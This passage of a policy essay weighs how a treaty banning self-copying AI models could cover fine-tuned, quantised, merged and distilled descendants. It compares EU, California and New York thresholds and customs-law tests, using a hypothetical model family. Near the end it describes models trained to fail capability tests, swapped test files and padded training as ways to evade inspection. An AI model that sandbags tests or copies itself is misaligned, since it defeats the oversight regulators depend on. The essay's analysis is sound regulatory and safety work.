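| Inherited ban | Forbidden | Not covered | In breach without knowing it | All copies and derived models are forbidden, but nobody can find them all |
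| Presumed breach | Suspended until tested | Not covered | In breach without knowing it, until tested | Holders must stop using derived models until they test them |
| Duty to test | Stays in use, but the developer must test it | Not covered | Misses a deadline without knowing it | Depends on holders coming forward |
| Separate judgment | Unaffected | Covered, if someone tests it | Lineage makes no difference | A finding applies to identical copies, but not to altered ones |

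An inherited ban is hardest to defend when a distilled model is harmless, because it takes away a lawful product without making anyone safer. Its supporters could reply that tests miss some dangerous models, and that a state should not rely on tests for the worst abilities. That argument is reasonable for fine-tuned copies of a model that could cause mass deaths, but weaker for a distilled model that started from random weights and learned from answers that never displayed the ability.

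A *safe harbour*, a legal rule that protects anyone who takes specified steps, would make the duty to test fairer. If a better test later found the ability in the Brazilian firm's model, the firm would still have to withdraw the model. But it would face no penalty, provided it had used an approved laboratory, given it the whole model and kept the records. Williams and colleagues suggest a related exemption for firms that modify a model whose original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk, even without its safeguards. This exemption could not cover models derived from a forbidden one, but it could help many developers who build on safer models.

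The three designs that depend on descent would all miss a self-copying model that a company had trained from scratch, because it would have no forbidden ancestor. The obvious fix is to prohibit the ability to self-copy in every model and use descent only to decide which models to test first.

Testing every model would be expensive because there are so many. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Assuming each test costs $10,000, testing them all would cost more than $20 billion. If a forbidden model had 200 known descendants, testing only those would cost $2 million. Regulators could instead regularly test only the largest models, a rule considered in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but they would then miss many small student models.

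Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits based on capability, but they use computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, likewise proposed a moratorium on AI systems above a limit on computing power. Prediction matters less for derived models that already exist, because inspectors can test them directly. A treaty could therefore limit new training by computation and judge existing models by their capabilities.

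**Unknown lineage.** A firm may not know that its model has a forbidden parent, because the merged model it downloaded was falsely described or because a lineage test missed the parent. It would be unfair to punish the firm for missing a deadline it had no reason to know about. But if the model can copy itself, the firm's honest mistake does not make the model any safer.

A treaty could separate control of the model from punishment of its owner. Any owner notified that a model descended from a forbidden one would have to suspend or test it, depending on the treaty's design. Only owners who knew about the lineage, or deliberately avoided finding out, would face penalties. If penalties required actual knowledge, developers would have a reason to keep no records.

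American law already uses a knowledge standard for some penalties of this kind. IAPS suggests that the government consider punishing covert distillation under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The act covers foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. It can also cover those who gave significant support, which might include the proxy services that sell access to models. The President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on anyone identified under the act, but none of them determines whether anyone may keep using the student model.

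If the Californian developer had posted its model online before the finding, thousands of people might have copies. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded their proposed training limit of 10^24 operations, many of them with open weights. Their draft would let people keep using these models but prohibit further training of any older model that took more than 10^23 operations to train. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

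These limits could stop a developer from turning an old model into a much more capable one, but they would do little about smaller changes. The Singapore firm's fine-tuning, which used about 6 × 10^21 operations in the earlier example, would not need approval. Gomes objects to compute-based rules for this reason, citing an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, weakened a model's safeguards.

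Gomes also argues more broadly against restricting open weights. Many countries cannot train advanced models themselves, so downloading and adapting someone else's is one of the few ways they can develop their own AI. If rich countries restrict this without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to move to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where regulators can see less of what they do. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that their employees used prohibited AI tools.

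This evidence shows that people get around restrictions on chips and software, but not how many would keep using a model that inspectors had found dangerous, especially if they could easily switch to a safer one. Gomes also accepts some duties on derived models, listing product liability for companies that deploy modified models among the useful safeguards. Gomes's main proposal is to build controls into chips to record training runs and limit unapproved ones.

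The displacement argument is strongest against an inherited ban, under which anyone who admits to having a derived model loses it. A duty to test gives honest developers more reason to come forward, because they can keep using a harmless model. States could also let developers report derived models without penalty for, say, 90 days after a finding. Download sites and cloud companies could remove known copies, making the model harder to find for people who weren't looking for the forbidden ability. Someone who wanted that ability could still keep a private copy under any of the four designs.

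## Where derivation could stop counting

A red line that covers derived models also needs a rule on where derivation ends. Developers build on one another's models, so without a limit, a finding against one popular model could eventually affect a large share of the models in use. Authorities in the European Union, California and New York have written cut-offs for derived models, but mainly to decide who must assess and document a modified model, not to free a model from a prohibition on its ancestor.

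### The one-third mark in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the European Commission also considers a firm a provider if it modifies another company's model in a way that significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

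Suppose the original model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train. The mark is then about 1.33 × 10^26. A firm that trains the model further for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 30 percent of the original amount, stays below the mark, even though that much compute would be enough to train one of the largest models from scratch.

If a modifier does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so the threshold for this original would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24, 40 times lower than if its computation were known. The firm that added 30 percent would then become a provider only because the original's developer had kept its figures secret.

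It also matters who does the training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. A red line should probably copy this rule, because otherwise a developer could escape a finding by training its own forbidden model further and renaming it.

When a firm becomes a provider by modifying a model, its duties mostly concern its own changes. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, all limited to the additional computation and data. But a firm that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

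The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold, and says in its *General FAQ* that it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines but considers case-by-case assessment necessary. It calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and uses it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

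### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 used fixed thresholds instead of a share. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a firm that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a large model would have counted as the developer of a new "covered model". With less fine-tuning, the result could have remained a "covered model derivative", and the original model's developer would have had to take reasonable care that the derivative did not cause critical harm.

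The fixed line is 30 percent of the original training compute for an original model that took 10^26 operations, but only 7.5 percent for one that took 4 × 10^26. A fixed line therefore becomes stricter, in relative terms, as original models grow.

The bill also had a drafting problem. The $10 million condition appears in both clauses, so a lightly fine-tuned copy would have been a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost that much. The main definition paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million, which suggests a price of about $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, fine-tuning with 2 × 10^25 operations costs $20 million and produces a derivative. Fine-tuning with 2 × 10^22 operations costs $20,000 and, under a literal reading of the bill, produces neither a derivative nor a new covered model. A quantised copy would have been a derivative at any price, because the clause on changes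 other than fine-tuning had no cost condition. The drafters probably did not intend to exclude cheap fine-tuning, which is by far the most common kind.

The developer would have needed to be able to shut down only the original and the derivatives it controlled, so a copy on somebody else's computer would have kept running.

California's current law, Senate Bill 53, has no separate category for derivatives. It defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore become a frontier model after another 2 × 10^25. Further training could not take it out of the category, because the total can only rise.

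The law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power that person "has used, or intends to use". A firm that adds 2 × 10^22 operations to the original in the example has a frontier model but is probably not a frontier developer, since it did almost none of the training. A firm that adds 1.2 × 10^26 is a frontier developer because of its own training alone. The wording leaves some doubt, because the model's total computing power includes work by earlier developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), discussing nearly identical wording in New York's law, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

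A frontier developer must also publish a new report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification, lets large developers describe how they decide what qualifies, and does not mention distillation. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when coverage depends on total compute.

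### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The definition also included any student model distilled from one, if the student's own computation cost more than $5 million.

At $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million pays for 5 × 10^24 operations. A student model trained with 10^24 operations would cost about $1 million and fall outside the clause. The cost included only the student's final training run, not the teacher's training.

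The definition of distillation narrowed the clause further, because it covered only a larger model training a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student as large as its teacher would not have qualified, and presumably neither would one that had learned the teacher's most dangerous skill but was much weaker at everything else. The teacher also had to meet the main definition, so a model distilled from a student would have been outside the clause unless that student was itself large and expensive enough.

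New York later removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier text with California's definition, which counts later training but has no distillation clause. Cooley confirms the removal and says the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the amendments brought New York into line with California, so the removal is weak evidence that anyone had found the clause unworkable.

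### How compute shares differ from content shares

The American de minimis rule exempts a foreign product that contains little controlled content. The one-third threshold in Europe and the fixed threshold in SB 1047 instead place new duties only on a firm that has changed a model a great deal. Neither exempts the modified model from anything, and neither did the 25 percent clause for data centres in the AI Diffusion Rule.

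The percentages also measure different things. A content share compares the controlled part with the whole product, while a compute share compares the new work with the old:

New work as a share of the total = s ÷ (1 + s)

Here s is the new training divided by the original training. A firm that reaches the European threshold, where s is one third, has done only a quarter of the total training in its model, and the original developer has done the rest.

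Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower mark for American reporting rules, which would count fine-tuning above 15 percent of the original training. They found that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, around 2 percent, once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original training. But their figure concerns improvement in general performance, not the loss of a particular ability. They also show three families of fine-tuned models, including one trained for mathematics, that scored better on tests after less than 10 percent additional training.

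An example using one family of models can help show what would happen if states used such shares to end a prohibition, and how the results would compare with those of other possible cut-offs.

### One family and seven cut-offs

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a base model and makes two versions of it. One, called the original here, took 4 × 10^26 operations in total and turns out to be able to copy itself. The other, its sibling, cannot, because the ability appeared only after the two versions separated. Other firms make six models from the original, directly or indirectly. An unrelated company also trains a model that can copy itself.

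| Model | How its developer made it | New training operations | Months after the original | Can it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Rounded the original's weights and posted the file online | None | 2 | Yes |
| Claims model | Fine-tuned the original on insurance claims | 2 × 10^22 (0.005%) | 6 | Yes |
| Extended model | Trained the original further on languages and law | 1.2 × 10^26 (30%) | 12 | Yes |
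| Merge | Averaged 20% of the original with 80% of its sibling | None | 14 | No |
| Student | Trained new weights on ordinary text, then on 800,000 of the original's outputs | 10^24 (0.25%) | 18 | Yes |
| Second student | Trained new weights, then used the student's replies to customers | 5 × 10^23 (0.125%) | 30 | No |
| Unrelated model | Trained from scratch, with no connection to the original | 4 × 10^26 | 20 | Yes |

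The student can copy itself because the 800,000 outputs included records of the original model managing servers. The second student learned only to answer customers politely.

The treaty covers every model derived from the original unless the chosen cut-off releases it. Each cut-off below applies alone.

| Cut-off | A model is free if |
|---|---|
| Compute share | Its developer added more than 25 percent of the original's training operations (or, in a stricter version, more than a third) |
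| Content share | The original supplied no more than 25 percent of its weights |
| Generations | It is more than one step from the original |
| Elapsed time | Its developer made it more than two years after the original |
| Public release | Its developer has published the weights |
| Change of class | Its developer turned a general assistant into a specialist tool |
| Capability test | It cannot copy itself |

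The first six cut-offs depend on descent, so they cannot bring in the unrelated model. The capability test applies to any model.

| Model | Compute share | Content share | Generations | Elapsed time | Public release | Change of class | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered |
| Claims model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Free | Covered |
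| Extended model | Free at 25%, covered at one third | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Merge | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Free |
| Student | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Second student | Covered | Free | Free | Free | Covered | Free | Free |
| Unrelated model | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Covered |

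### Compute share

At a threshold of 25 percent, the treaty does not cover the extended model, even though the model can still copy itself. At a threshold of one third, the treaty covers it, but its developer could avoid coverage by spending about $14 million on another 1.4 × 10^25 operations of any kind of training.

The student's weights are entirely new, yet it counts as almost unchanged under the treaty because 10^24 operations are only 0.25 percent of the original's training. The second student's share, however, is 50 percent when measured against its own teacher, so the treaty does not cover it. A treaty would have to specify which earlier model counts as the starting point.

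A developer could game the measure by padding, or running extra training that has little effect on the model. This would be expensive for the largest models, since 25 percent of the original's training costs about $100 million. If the treaty instead compared each model with its immediate parent, and that parent were a distilled student, 25 percent of the parent's training would cost only $250,000.

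Inspectors would need training logs, which they could check against invoices for computing power. They would have to look for developers overstating how much computing power they used, whereas most compute thresholds give developers a reason to understate it.

### Content share

The content-share test can exempt the merged model without harm, but it also exempts the student model, which is a problem. The student contains none of the original's weights, so its content share is zero no matter how much it learned from the original.

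The merge is harmless because the original model gained the ability after the sibling had separated from it, and merging dilutes only what each parent learned after that split. If the ability had come from their shared base, the 20 percent figure would have been meaningless, so a low share is reassuring only if investigators know when the ability appeared.

A firm could also merge in stages. If it merged 20 percent of the original into the sibling, then merged 20 percent of the original into the result, the original's share would be 36 percent. A third round would bring it to 48.8 percent. Because each round looks small, the treaty would have to count the total share.

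An inspector who has both parents and the merge can often calculate the share. In a plain average, the first parent's share is:

a = (w − w₂) ÷ (w₁ − w₂)

With the weights from the earlier example, w₁ is 0.1372, w₂ is 0.1290 and the merged weight w is 0.1331, so the calculation gives 0.5. Repeating it on thousands of other weights should give the same answer. The method works less well if the firm fine-tuned the merged model afterwards, and it doesn't work at all without the sibling's file.

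### Generations and elapsed time

A one-generation limit, like the one on the technology route of the foreign direct product rule, exempts the second student. That happens to be the right result here. If the second student had been trained on the first student's server records instead of its replies to customers, it might well have acquired the ability, and the treaty would still have exempted it.

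A limit on the number of derivation steps is also the easiest to evade. A firm could quantise the original model, restore the file to its normal format and fine-tune that copy. The fine-tuned model would then be two steps from the original, although the extra step changed almost nothing. States could ignore trivial steps, but they would then need a test for what counts as trivial. They would also need records of who made which model from which, because comparing weights shows that two models are related but not how many steps separate them.

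The two-year limit gives the same results in this family. It is a much shorter version of the 20-year period in the old nuclear guidelines, which applied to new plants and did not release old ones. A time limit makes some sense if it is meant to spare developers from tracing their models' ancestors indefinitely. But a model's capabilities do not weaken with time, so a firm could keep the original's weights for 25 months, fine-tune them and sell the result legally.

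Under this cut-off, a firm would want to prove that its model did not exist before a certain day, which would be harder than it seems. Depositing a hash of the model would not help, because a hash shows only that the file existed by the day it was deposited. The model's knowledge of recent events would be some evidence, but the firm could have added it to an old model with a little extra training. Dated training logs and computing invoices would be more convincing.

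### Public release

Under the public-release cut-off, the red line stops applying to the quantised copy two months after the original appears, only because the developer uploaded it. It is the derived model closest to the original and can copy itself just as well. This would be a perverse result, since anyone in the world could then run the model.

Publication generally ends export control, but a red line on self-copying is supposed to stop people from running the model at all, and stopping them becomes more urgent once the model is published.

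Anyone can meet this cut-off in an afternoon by putting the weights online, so there is hardly any need to game it. A treaty could require the weights to stay online for a certain time, but that would only spread them further. Evidence is easy to collect because an inspector can download the file. This cut-off gives the worst result of the seven, although it is the only one that needs almost no technical work.

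The treaty would also have to settle whether the release exempts models that other people make from the published file. If it does, someone could fine-tune the quantised copy and sell the result without restriction, while the claims model, made directly from the original, would remain forbidden.

### Change of class and customs law

When a product is made in several countries, customs officers have to decide which one it comes from. Many legal systems give the product a new origin if the work done in the last country transformed it enough. American courts call this *substantial transformation* and ask whether the work produced a new article with a distinctive name, character or use.

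The wording goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court case over corks that the brewer Anheuser-Busch imported from Spain. The company cleaned, steamed and coated the corks so that they would not spoil the beer it exported. It then sought a refund of the import duty, arguing that it had manufactured the corks in the United States. The court disagreed because the treatment had not turned the corks into a different product.

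In 1982, the US Court of International Trade similarly held that a finished leather upper was the essence of a shoe and that adding a sole did not substantially transform the upper. Uniroyal had imported the uppers from Indonesia, and the Stride Rite Corporation attached the soles. If this work had substantially transformed the uppers, Stride Rite would have counted as their "ultimate purchaser" under the rules on marking goods with their origin.

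Other origin rules rely on tariff codes, which sort goods into numbered chapters and headings. Wheat is in chapter 10 and flour is in chapter 11, so under a rule that requires a change of chapter, flour milled from imported wheat originates in the country that milled it. Such rules are more predictable than a judgment about a good's character, but they work only if someone has drawn up suitable classes.

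No such classes exist for AI models. If states separated general assistants from specialist tools, the claims model would change class and would no longer be covered. Its name and use have changed, but it can still copy itself. The extended model would stay covered despite 6,000 times as much new training, because it is still a general assistant.

A court that followed the shoe case would probably keep the claims model covered. The original model's weights are the essence of the claims model, much as the upper was the essence of the shoe, and the insurance training corresponds to the sole. Under American rules for marking goods from Canada and Mexico, a change in end use is also not enough by itself to give a good a new origin, and neither is diluting a material with something that leaves its characteristics materially unchanged. The rule on end use would apply to the claims model, and the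 rule on dilution resembles the problem with merges.

Developers could game a class system by mislabeling their models. A firm could sell a general assistant as a "contract review tool" and instruct it not to answer other questions. An inspector would have to test the model on a wide range of tasks, which takes nearly as much work as testing for the forbidden ability. The legal standard is also vague enough for well-advised companies to get it wrong, as Applied Materials did when it relied on substantial transformation for its chip-making machines.

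Some strange results can be acceptable in customs law because officials mainly need to assign each product to one country. Counting the flour as Italian instead of Canadian makes nobody less safe. But a model subject to a red line keeps its abilities when it moves to a new class.

### A fresh capability test

The capability test classifies every model in the family correctly, but only because the example assumes a perfect test. It covers the student model that the content-share test missed, exempts the harmless merged model, and is the only test that covers the unrelated model.

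Tests can miss abilities that a model has, and owners can make that more likely. A firm could train its model to fail tasks that look like the test, or give the laboratory a different file from the one it sells. Inspectors can guard against a substituted file by comparing its hash with that of the version on sale. To guard against a model trained to fail, they would need test tasks that the firm has not seen and permission to try to restore the ability with further training.

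The capability test is the most demanding of the seven because the laboratory needs the weights, enough computing power to run the model, and a closed network in which the model can safely try to copy itself. The result applies only to the file tested, so if the firm later fine-tuned the merge, someone would have to decide whether to test it again.

### Combining descent with a capability test

The weaknesses of these tests partly cancel out if a rule uses descent to select which models to examine and capability to determine how to treat them. Some possible combinations give these results for the same family, again assuming an accurate capability test.

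| Combination | Models that need a test | Models with the ability that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Any descent brings a model in, and only a passed test releases it | 6 | The unrelated model |
| The same, but only for models made within two years of the original | 5 | The unrelated model |
| Either a low content share or a passed test releases a model | 3 | The student and the unrelated model |
| The prohibition applies to every model, and descent decides which to test first | 7 | None |

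The third combination skips three tests by relying on the content share, so it misses the student model. If states required both a low share and a passed test, they would have to test the merged model anyway, and the share would add no information about the ability. The share could still help inspectors test the most likely cases first.

A time limit does less harm when combined with other rules than on its own. After two years, developers would no longer automatically have to trace and test new models. But a model that could copy itself would remain forbidden, and inspectors could still test any model they had reason to suspect.

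Compute share could also determine who is responsible, as it does in European law. The developer of the extended model can pay for 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training, so it can presumably pay for a thorough test, whereas the insurance firm spent only about $20,000. The treaty could require the original model's developer to pay for testing when the modifier's compute share is below a threshold, and the modifier to pay when it is above.

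The hardest design choice is whether a passed test should also exempt later models derived from the one that passed. Suppose the merge passes and five other firms fine-tune it. If the pass exempts all models derived from the merge, none of those firms has to test anything. A dishonest firm could then suppress the ability just enough to pass, and a customer could restore it with a little training. If the pass exempts only the merge, all five firms have to test their models, and so do the firms that build on theirs. The burden would grow with every generation, even if no model in that branch had ever shown the ability.

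States could offer two kinds of pass. An ordinary pass would exempt only the exact file, identified by its hash. A stronger pass would also exempt models derived from that file, but only if the laboratory had tried and failed to restore the ability through a set amount of further training. The relearning test that Lee and colleagues ran with Korean worked in a similar way. A firm with a harmless student that started from random weights should have a good chance of earning the stronger pass, while a firm that had only trained the claims model to refuse requests to copy itself should not.
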